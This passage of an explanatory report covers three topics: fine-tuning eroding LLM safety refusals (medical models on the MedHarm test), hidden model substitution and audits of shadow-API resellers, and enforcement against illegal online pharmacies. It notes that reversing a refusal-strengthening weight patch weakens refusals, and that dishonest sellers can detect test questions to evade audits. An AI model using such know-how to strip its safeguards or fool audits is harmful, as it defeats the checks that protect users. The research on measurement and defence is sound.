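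Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers don't realise they are releasing a less safe model. Testing it only on the job it was built for won't reveal the problem, because a model can get better at that job whether it becomes more or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on school maths problems. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, and its rate of harmful answers to a separate set of dangerous questions rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. A smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 57.7% to 72.8% at maths, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

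### Two tests of UltraMedical

Some medical models have lost far more of their safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a test of 1,100 dangerous medical questions, with 110 in each of ten categories such as covert poisoning, lethal overdoses and harm to a fetus. AI models drafted the questions, and people with medical training rewrote or discarded the implausible ones. About 40% use a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report.

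The main measure is the unsafe response rate, the percentage of questions to which a model's reply contains any unsafe medical content, even if the reply is partial or hedged. An OpenAI model scored the replies, and its scores matched those of human annotators on 91% of 200 sampled questions. The results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and four models derived from it were as follows.

| Model | Origin | Unsafe response rate |
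|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta's raw model | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta's instruction and safety training | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | Medical fine-tune of the Instruct model | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | Medical fine-tune of the Instruct model | 61.2% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | Fine-tune of the raw model on medical and safety examples | 23.9% |

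UltraMedical, from a group at Tsinghua University, did about as badly as the raw model, so Meta's safety training seems to have had almost no remaining effect. In 47.5% of cases, it gave guidance concrete enough to act on.

The other fine-tune of the Instruct model kept nearly all of its refusals, so medical training doesn't have to destroy them. Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective matters as well as the data, but they didn't test the two separately, so their results don't show which part of the training made the difference. The maker's standing didn't predict the scores either. The model that scored 4.8% came from what looks like a personal account on Hugging Face, while one from John Snow Labs, an established medical AI company, scored 62.7%.

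A second study seems to contradict the result for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. The models had to refuse or reply with a plan built from 11 robot skills. Another AI model judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The UltraMedical models broke these principles less often than the general-purpose Llama models they came from.

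Both studies tested an UltraMedical model built on Llama 3.1, probably the same 8-billion-parameter one, though Nakao and Takemoto identify their models only by family. But the tests have little in common. MedHarm prompts models for dangerous knowledge in prose, whereas the robot study prompts them for actions in a rigid computer format. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier findings that models trained to refuse in ordinary conversation refuse much less reliably when they must produce structured output.

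The starting points also differed. All 17 Llama-family models in the robot study broke the principles in more than 60% of cases, so the general-purpose versions had plenty of room to improve. In MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 1.6%, which left almost no room to improve. Both results can therefore be correct. Fine-tuning may have removed UltraMedical's refusals to explain how to poison someone, while making a robot that rarely refused anything slightly safer.

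UltraMedical was atypical of the medical models in the robot study. In seven of the 14 pairs of medical and general-purpose models, the medical version did better, and the average difference of 3.4 points could easily have been due to chance. The Aloe models did worse than their counterparts, which is consistent with MedHarm, where Aloe was much less safe than Meta's Instruct model.

### How far to trust the numbers

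Vishnubhotla, Fraser and their colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada argue that results like these depend heavily on how researchers measure safety. They combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and found that the choice of questions can reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

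The results also depend on the automated judge. One judge checks whether the model did what the user asked, while another, Meta's Llama Guard, checks whether the answer is harmful. A model can answer a dubious question harmlessly, so the two measures can disagree. For the smallest Llama model, they often moved in opposite directions as training continued.

Judge models can also label useless answers as unsafe. When the team fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models began to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with crimes. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a crime. One Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after such training, and this error may account for much of the rise.

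Chance also affects the results. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with five random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Programming mistakes can distort results even more. Paramkusham detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and at first missed those with a curly apostrophe, which made one Llama model look several times as compliant as it was.

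None of these problems plausibly explains the result for UltraMedical. The increase was about 60 points, far more than the variation between seeds, and a judge that mistakes gibberish for dangerous content is unlikely to find usable instructions in almost half of the replies. The other fine-tune's increase from 1.6% to 4.8% is much less certain, since it might disappear with a different training run or judge. The objection about the choice of questions still applies to both figures, which measure the models' responses to MedHarm rather than their general safety.

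### What model cards disclose

A customer may not learn about weakened refusals from a model card, the page that describes a model on a hub, because few cards mention safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, surveyed model cards on Hugging Face in January 2026. They collected 2,688 models that other people had derived from four popular small models, and kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. According to an AI model that read each of these cards, 1,067 described the task the model was for, but only 147 (5.5% of the 2,688 models) mentioned safety-related aims or measures. For models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353, or 9.7%.

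Even these percentages probably overstate how many makers took precautions, because the safety notes in Han and Takahashi's list of models include a statement that the maker had deliberately removed the refusals.

A safety note on a model's card may reassure customers, but it is also weak evidence of how the model behaves. Han and Takahashi tested eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B. According to its card, one was trained on an Nvidia dataset of content-safety examples, yet it scored 14.2 points lower on safety than Meta's Instruct version. Another model, whose card didn't mention safety, scored 6.2 points higher than the Instruct version.

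### What a small provider can do cheaply

The obvious first step is to test the model again after fine-tuning. This takes little work, because public sets of harmful questions are short (the one Fraser and colleagues used has 440) and small models run on modest hardware. The provider should put the same questions to the original model, since the change matters more than the absolute score. Fraser and colleagues also recommend measuring whether the answers are coherent. Reading a few dozen answers would catch the single-letter replies and the apostrophe mistake.

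If the model does badly, the provider can put a filter in front of it. Li and colleagues found that the smallest version of Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the MedHarm questions and cut the unsafe response rate of OpenBioLLM-8B, another medical model, from 61.8% to 0.1%. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 46% of the questions.

Filters also block honest users' questions. Llama Guard blocked 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical exam questions, or 6.4% according to the study's appendix. A doctor who asks how to prevent a sedative from stopping a patient's breathing may get a stock refusal. People with dangerous questions get the same refusal, even when a good answer would have directed them to an emergency service. Customers who download the model don't get the filter.

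Other repairs change the model itself. The evidence is mixed on adding safety examples to the training data, which seems the most natural of these repairs. Aloe's makers did this, and their model was much safer than the raw one they started from. When Paramkusham mixed in preferred replies from a public set of Anthropic's training dialogues, compliance with harmful requests rose by 9.6 points on average. The two studies used different data and different starting models, so a provider can't assume that every dataset described as safety data will help.

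A method called SafeLoRA uses the difference between a developer's raw and instruct models to represent the safety training, and adjusts any weight changes from fine-tuning that differ too much from it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a version that cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But for a Qwen model of the same size trained on science questions, even the safest version gave harmful answers slightly more often than ordinary fine-tuning did, and was almost ten points less accurate.

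Han and Takahashi propose a patch that needs no further training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original instruct model, record its internal activity as lists of numbers, and subtract the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $v$ associated with recognising and refusing harmful requests. The patch then changes selected weight matrices $W$ in the fine-tuned model by

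$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used for small models, that part grows by 20%. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single data-centre chip, and the same patch fits every model derived from the same original. Reversing the patch's sign would weaken refusals instead.

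The patch raised the average safety score of the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the Instruct model's 55.8. It also made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. On four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, which is closer in size to the medical models, the patch raised safety by only 1.3 points and lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 4.4.

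These averages depend on the judges as well. The study's three AI judges all agreed on only 22.4% of responses, and relying on one of them could turn the small models' safety gain into a loss. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives also got worse overall once the score included cybersecurity, needless refusals and general ability. Han and Takahashi therefore advise providers to test the model with and without the patch before releasing it for high-stakes uses.

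## Resellers who do not say which model they serve

A firm can check how fine-tuning changed a model only if it knows what the original model was. Firms that rent access through a reseller have to trust the reseller about this, because the reseller can label any model's answers with the name of the model the customer picked.

### Why people buy from resellers

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic also excludes China. Many people there couldn't pay anyway, because they have no overseas credit card. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes the resellers who serve these customers. They take payment through Alipay or WeChat and usually charge 70% to 90% less than the developer.

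Some of the discount comes from arbitrage. A flat-rate subscription costs far less than the same amount of use at per-request prices, so a reseller can charge less by splitting one subscription among several customers. Some resellers may also use accounts opened with stolen cards. Others save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Several Chinese developers have claimed the real profit lies in selling customers' logs as training data, but Qian notes that nobody has verified how common this is.

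The market is large. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). One seller may run many servers, so this is not a count of sellers. No hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of the relays, so no single host could shut the trade down. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

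*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a service works. The reseller's server checks the customer's key, picks an account from a pool, attaches that account's credentials, and forwards the request to the developer. It then passes back the answer and records how many tokens (fragments of text) to charge for. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the reseller, but the reseller decrypts the request in between and can read or change anything. It also controls the answer, model name and token count that the customer sees.

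### The shadow-API audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these services. It defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access to proprietary models through its own credentials, bypasses the developer's regional limits and doesn't document where it sends requests. The definition excludes companies such as OpenRouter, which also pass on requests but disclose their routing.

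Zhang and colleagues found the services through other researchers' code. They started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' web addresses, collected new addresses from the code they found, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They ended with 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

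Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, so a customer who discovered that one of them had cheated would have trouble working out whom to sue. Only one of the 17 services had a valid Chinese internet registration, and four had closed by the time of writing.

The team audited three popular services, which they call A, E and H, by testing eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each. Of these 24 endpoints (one model at one service), 11, or 45.83%, failed a fingerprint check. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than they should have.

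Fingerprinting works because models answer the same question in recognisably different ways. The auditor chooses a small set of questions that bring out these differences and puts them to every model on a reference list. Software converts each model's answers into a list of numbers, so that answers from the same model end up close together. The auditor then does the same for the service under test and takes the nearest reference model as the match.

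A match is evidence of which model answered, but not proof. The method names the nearest model on its list even if the real one isn't there. Hidden instructions from the reseller can change how a genuine model answers, and someone could train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. To measure the error rate, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three of which substituted a different model. The method missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so 11 failures are hard to dismiss, though the individual matches are less convincing than the total.

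| What the endpoint resembled | Model sold → closest match (service) |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | GPT-5 → GLM-4-9B (A and E); GPT-4o-mini → Qwen2.5-7B (H); DeepSeek-Chat → Gemma-2-9B (H) |
| The same developer's non-reasoning model | DeepSeek-Reasoner → DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |
| An older release | DeepSeek-Chat → DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A) |
| A model with a higher official price | GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o (A); GPT-5-mini → GPT-5 (H); Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash (A and E) |

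Cost-cutting doesn't seem to explain the last row. A reseller might send requests to whichever related model it has an account for, or the fingerprints of related models might be easy to confuse.

The GPT-5 result is also odd, because A and E scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult maths competition. If they had answered with GLM-4-9B, their scores should have been far lower. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, on the same competition and it scored 3.33%. In a separate statistical test, the services' answers also differed from the official ones. Most likely, both services used something other than plain GPT-5 at least some of the time, but not GLM-4-9B throughout.

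The largest loss of accuracy came at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money. The three drops were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a shared cause, such as a common supplier or a setting that all three handled alike. By contrast, GPT-5-mini's results on the same questions agreed with the official API's more than 92% of the time at every reseller.

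The resellers' models gave more harmful answers than the official ones in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The team sent harmful requests in disguised forms and had another model score the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. For GPT-5-mini, answers to requests in a simple text encoding scored 0.04 at service A and 0.02 at OpenAI, both close to zero. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers to requests written backwards scored 0.90 at Google and about 0.67 at the resellers. The resellers' version wasn't necessarily safer, since a model that reasons less may fail to decipher the request. The audit therefore provides little evidence that resellers weaken refusals, but a customer can't assume the official model's safety results apply to the version they bought.

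Zhang and colleagues don't extend the endpoint results to the other 14 services. They found all 17 through academic code, so they don't treat them as typical of the market. Their measurements cover only September to December 2025, and resellers often change suppliers. They also stress that a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint doesn't prove the operator meant to deceive anyone.

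### A second audit, a year later

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price differed from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a low price is at most a weak warning. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but their 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

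Some results also changed within weeks. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven had gained or lost a flag. A customer therefore can't rely on one test to know what a reseller will serve next month.

Four of the resellers returned tool calls even though the request had turned them off. A tool call is an instruction for the customer's software to do something, such as run a command, so a program that ran one could take an action its owner had forbidden. None of the four returned such calls in the second round, and the team found no malicious content in 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions.

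For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. They may have added long hidden instructions or miscounted, and the customer can't tell which. At one reseller, the account balance showed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

### Hosts that openly serve the same model

Quality varies even among companies that trade under their own names. Many hosts offer the same open-weight models and compete on price and speed. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six such models. On a short maths test, Llama 3.3 70B scored from 40% to 75% across 11 hosts. One host's version was close to normal on general knowledge but did very badly on problems with several steps, so a customer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the fault. More expensive hosts were faster,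 but price had almost no correlation with accuracy.

Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Token Arena* (2026) measured 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on AIME, a math exam, differed by at most 9.5 points. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the official price, while speed and the length of text they accepted varied much more.

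Developers of open-weight models have noticed the problem because users blame them for it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts, and it later published a set of tests for hosts when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the bad scores users had reported came from wrong settings for how the model picks its next word. When the company tested various hosts, it still found widespread differences from its own API.

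Many of these faults are probably unintentional. A contributor to vLLM, a popular program for running models, got poor results on Moonshot's earlier test and traced them to a compatibility problem with the template that formats conversations, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Hosts also compress models by storing each weight with fewer digits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The compressed models also scored about as well on most standard tests, so customers may lose little on everyday tasks. But these comparisons of hosts measured accuracy, speed and tool use, not whether the models still refuse harmful requests as reliably.

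### What checking costs and who would pay

The easiest remedy is for resellers to publish where they send each request. Reputable routing companies already do this. A reseller whose accounts break the developer's terms can't, because the developer would close those accounts. Customers would also have to believe what the reseller published.

Hardware attestation lets customers check which model is running without relying on the seller's honesty. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot alter, and issue a signed record of the software and weights loaded there. The customer compares this record with a published reference. Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. The chip produced 15% fewer tokens per second with a single request, but less than 3% fewer with 64 simultaneous requests. The main obstacle is that hosts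 have to choose to offer attestation. Honest hosts would bear the cost and gain only if customers knew to ask for it.

A reseller of Claude or GPT never has the weights, so attesting the model doesn't help. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes sealing the forwarding software instead, so that customers can check that it passes requests on unchanged. The developer could also sign each answer together with the name of the model that produced it, but a developer that prohibits resale has little reason to build a feature for resellers' customers.

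Customers can also buy answers and test them, which is now cheap for open-weight models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely each of the host's answers is under that model. It adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, then counts those that still look out of place. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip. Across 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In simulations where a host answered 10% of requests with another model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 configurations. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

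This method needs the model's weights, so it can't check resellers of models whose weights are private. Wu and colleagues instead compared resellers with the official API. Customers in blocked countries, who depend most on resellers, can't run that test themselves because they can't use the official API. A dishonest seller can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, so testers need new questions and accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

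Large customers have a reason to pay for their own tests. He et al. found that choosing the cheapest host that passed their tests saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive host. A small customer may spend less on the model than the tests would cost, so it would rather wait for someone else to publish results. Moonshot pays for some testing because bad hosts damage its reputation, and it plans to publish a ranking. Its full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

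Commercial sites now test resold models, and several resellers display "model verification passed" badges, according to Zhang and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that such sites publish too little information on false alarms for a score to be treated as a guarantee. Until the sites publish their error rates, the badges may be only weak evidence that a reseller serves the model it claims to.

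## Unlicensed online pharmacies

Unlike supplement makers, sellers of prescription drugs in the United States need a licence, and each order needs a prescription. Thousands of websites ignore both rules. Many of their operators live abroad or hide their identities, so American courts can seldom reach them. Governments and drug companies have instead pressured the intermediaries these sellers need, mainly banks, search engines and the companies that register web addresses. Computer scientists measured some of the effects by placing hundreds of test orders.

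### What the law requires

In 2022, the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the bodies that license pharmacies, set out three minimum conditions for selling prescription drugs online. The pharmacy must be licensed in its own state and every state it ships to. It must require a valid prescription, based on a legally established relationship between patient and prescriber. It may sell only drugs that the FDA has authorised.

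Controlled substances, such as opioids and the tranquilliser Xanax, are subject to stricter rules. *DEA Operation Meltdown*, by DeWitt, DiGuglielmo and Dresser, explains that the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 requires online pharmacies that dispense these drugs to obtain a special modification of their registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Act also sets rules for their reports and websites. A pharmacy that knowingly dispenses controlled substances online without the modification risks prosecution and the loss of its registration. The Act doesn't cover Viagra and antibiotics, which aren't controlled substances, but the three general conditions still apply to them.

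American pharmacies have good reason to fear losing their registration, but sellers abroad who never had one don't. Customers often can't tell the two apart. In a 2021 survey that NABP cites, 45% of Americans wrongly believed that the FDA or state regulators had approved every website offering them prescription medicines, as did 59% of those who had bought medicines online.

These customers receive anything from working drugs to poison. Federal prosecutors alleged in 2024 that one network had sold millions of pills containing synthetic opioids through fake online drugstores, and that at least nine people had died. NABP also cites a Korean study of erectile dysfunction drugs in which 37% of samples had no active ingredient and 26% contained toxins such as lead or arsenic. Those percentages may not apply to other drugs or countries.

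### Where the 96% comes from

The US Trade Representative said in January 2025 that 96% of the world's roughly 35,000 online pharmacies break the law, according to Kurtenbach's *Most of the world's 35,000 online pharmacies are run illegally* (2025). These numbers match an older count by LegitScript, a company that vets online merchants for payment companies and internet platforms. LegitScript's *Opioid Sales on the Dark Web* (2018) cites a 2016 report that found 30,000 to 35,000 sites and a failure rate of about 96%. The government's figure therefore probably describes the market as it was nine years earlier.

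To make such a count, reviewers look for sites that sell medicines and check each one against the legal requirements. NABP does this too, and nearly 95% of the sites it evaluated between 2008 and 2018 failed, according to its *Internet Drug Outlet Report* (2018). But NABP sets out to find illegal sellers, so this percentage doesn't measure the share of all online pharmacies that are illegal. NABP's list of sites to avoid grew from more than 11,000 in 2018 to more than 40,000 domain names in 2022. Expert estimates of the number of active illegal sites stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 over that period, so the list probably grew because of more searching rather than a larger market.

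Counting websites also exaggerates the illegal sellers' share of the trade, because a seller with a hundred copies of one shop counts a hundred times in the 96%. LegitScript's *Healthcare Merchant Certification* estimates that only 2,000 to 3,000 merchants run all of the sites. If 4% of the sites are legal, and each of those 1,200 to 1,400 sites belongs to a different pharmacy, roughly half of the merchants operate legally, though the real proportion may be quite different.

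LegitScript has a commercial interest in the 96% figure, which it quotes in a sales sheet offering payment companies its certification as a way to keep illegal pharmacies out. The Center for Safe Internet Pharmacies, an industry group, commissioned LegitScript's *The Internet Pharmacy Market in 2016* (2016). According to the report's summary, voluntary measures by internet and payment companies had disrupted the illegal trade, a conclusion that suits companies hoping to avoid regulation. NABP isn't neutral either, because it certifies pharmacies and runs the .pharmacy domain. Illegal sites probably far outnumber legal ones, but an independent count would be more convincing.

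### How an order reaches the customer

Most illegal pharmacies belong to an affiliate programme, a business that supplies the shop's web pages, takes payment and arranges shipping of the drugs. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, bring in customers for a commission of 30% to 50%. One programme can therefore serve thousands of sites that look like separate shops.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traces one such sale. On 27 October 2010, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a domain name registered nine days earlier through a Russian company. A computer in China translated the name into a numerical address, one in Brazil supplied the shop's pages, and one in Turkey took the customer's card details. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the order arrived ten days later from Chennai, India. The affiliate programme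 was based in Russia.

A prosecutor would need help from half a dozen countries to dismantle this business. But it would also stop making money if it lost any one of these services and couldn't replace it, so the researchers looked for the one that was hardest to replace.

### The payment bottleneck

Levchenko and colleagues gathered almost a billion links from three months of spam and followed enough of them to cover 98% of the total. They identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands that sold medicines, counterfeit software or imitation luxury goods. They then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 were charged in the end. The card issuer told the team which bank had handled each payment for the seller.

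Only 13 banks handled the 76 payments. The researchers estimated that three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. Because they weighted each programme by the volume of email advertising it rather than by its sales, a shop that sent little spam but had many loyal customers would hardly count. They also assumed that all of a programme's sites used the same bank, which their orders almost always confirmed.

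A concentrated service is a good target only if sellers can't quickly find a substitute. The study's figures for three services show this.

| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers in the spam data | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar: almost 40% | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | One Romanian host: just over 10% | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
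| Bank account for card payments | Three banks: over 95% | Several days or weeks, plus set-up fees |

Few banks want these pharmacies as customers. In a later study, *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain that when a buyer disputes a charge and the merchant has disappeared, the merchant's bank has to cover the refund. Banks and payment firms that accept high-risk merchants therefore charge fees of 10% or more, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days.

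This money works like a bond: the pharmacy may lose it if the account closes, even if courts never find the owner's other assets. A pharmacy that sells $2 million worth of pills a month would have $600,000 to $1.2 million held at its bank.

The threat of disputed charges also gives illegal pharmacies a reason to deliver. Of the 56 orders that Levchenko and colleagues paid for, 49 arrived, and most of the other seven seem to have been delayed rather than fraudulent. But customers can dispute only what they notice, and a wrong dose usually isn't obvious, so the payment system does much less to keep the drugs safe.

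### What happened when banks closed the accounts

By late 2011, companies that owned brands such as Viagra had begun to use this weakness. A company would buy from an illegal shop and send the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The card network then identified the seller's bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. That June, Visa had also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines.

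McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software through this campaign. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, so they could compare accounts that were the subject of a complaint with accounts that fell out of use for other reasons. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same programme.

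| Next attempt to buy | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced pharmacies to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. For software sellers, the share that stopped was about twice as high after a complaint. The groups are small, the 38% is based on only six accounts, and some programmes may have resumed after the study ended. The sellers' own statements are stronger evidence. In late November 2011, one software programme told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all such programmes had closed,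 though the researchers knew of two that kept their banks.

The difference between the software and pharmacy trades came largely from how thoroughly complainants pursued each. A major software company complained about every programme and every new bank account a programme opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept them. Pharmacies were more numerous, more profitable and more sophisticated, and the complaints against them were less comprehensive, so a pharmacy that lost its account could usually find another bank.

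The complaints procedure also had a gap, because only a brand's owner could complain that a shop was infringing it. The two surviving software programmes removed the complaining company's products and kept selling counterfeits of other brands. Some pharmacies likewise replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent, to avoid trademark complaints. This would have protected the drug company's brand without making patients safer, since the shop could still sell pills without a prescription.

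Even so, the campaign hurt the pharmacies. Some lost more than $1 million in held-back revenue when they changed banks. To screen out investigators, several began phoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence, which drove away real buyers too. One affiliate complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm," and another reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

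Other pharmacies disguised their business. Each card payment has a code for the type of merchant, and in 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacy payments had the correct one. Two years later, about 70% of recent payments had a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. This disguise is fragile because a false code breaks the card networks' rules whatever the shop sells. Anyone can report it, and many banks close such accounts as soon as they find out.

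These results fit the app store example, in which removal deterred a firm only if the store caught it often enough and the firm couldn't easily return. A seller can be caught with an undercover order, which costs a few tens of dollars and can get its account closed within weeks. Unlike the drug companies, the software company also made it nearly impossible for sellers to return. Payment companies have since put similar pressure on sites that host image-generation models, though someone who gives a model away for free has no merchant account to lose.

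### Whether sellers have escaped the card networks

Card networks later stopped relying only on complaints. Visa hired LegitScript to identify illegal pharmacy networks, according to Visa's *Pharmaceutical Guidelines Overview* (2014), and the two companies wrote Visa's *Online Pharmacy Guide for Acquirers* (2016) for merchants' banks. By 2018, Visa and Mastercard required all pharmacies that took card payments remotely to pass extra certification or review, according to LegitScript's *Healthcare Merchant Certification* (2018). Both networks accept certification from LegitScript or NABP. LegitScript therefore counts the illegal pharmacies, helped write Visa's guidance on them and sells one of the accepted certificates.

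Certification also works against unlicensed pharmacies that sell generic drugs, because a bank can turn away an uncertified pharmacy without waiting for a trademark owner to complain. It doesn't help banks detect a pharmacy that poses as a cosmetics shop.

NABP reported in 2022 that illegal pharmacies had responded to the stricter card rules by using more cryptocurrency, wire transfers and money laundering. It gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much this has weakened payment controls. Cards were once almost indispensable, and an earlier study by McCoy and others found that one large online pharmacy received over 95% of its revenue through them. In 2012, programmes that had lost their card accounts tried Western Union, bank transfers, PayPal and Bitcoin, and by all accounts the software sellers among them failed.

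Cryptocurrency is much more familiar now than it was in 2012, but a pharmacy that accepts nothing else probably still loses customers to those that take cards. How many it loses depends on what it sells. Someone looking for cheap Viagra has plenty of alternatives, whereas someone addicted to opioids may go to much more trouble to pay. If so, blocking card payments is least effective against sales of the most dangerous drugs.

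Social media has weakened control over advertising more clearly than control over payment. In 2018, NABP easily found posts promoting prescription drugs. Most sent readers to an illegal pharmacy's website rather than selling drugs directly, so the seller still needed a domain name and a way to take payment. A seller who arranges everything through a messaging app and accepts cryptocurrency needs neither a website nor a bank. There appears to be no reliable estimate of how much of the trade works this way.

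### Advertising, search and delivery

Google sold advertising to Canadian pharmacies that illegally shipped prescription drugs to American customers. In August 2011, it agreed to forfeit $500 million, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. The sum covered the pharmacies' sales as well as Google's advertising income from them, so Google lost far more than it had earned. Prosecutors could collect it because Google, unlike many of the sellers, was easy to find and able to pay. They did the same with the delivery company UPS, which agreed in 2013 to forfeit $40 million over shipments for illegal online pharmacies.

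According to NABP, most large advertising platforms began restricting pharmacy advertisements after the Google case. Illegal sellers then put more effort into social media and into reaching the top of ordinary search results, where they pay nothing per click.

Search engines have since taken some action against those results, often relying on FDA warning letters. The FDA publishes the names of the websites it warns, and Microsoft's Bing removes them from its American results. Google committed to doing the same for sites whose letters concern illegal opioid sales. An anonymous pharmacy can ignore a letter as easily as a supplement maker can, but it can still lose customers when its site is removed from search results. This only affects sites the FDA has named, and a network with thousands of sites can promote another.

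### Domain names and the registrars who sell them

A registrar sells domain names to the public, and a registry manages all the names with a particular ending, such as .org. Either can suspend a name so that it no longer leads to a website. If a registrar suspends a name without locking it, the owner can move it to a more tolerant registrar and keep operating.

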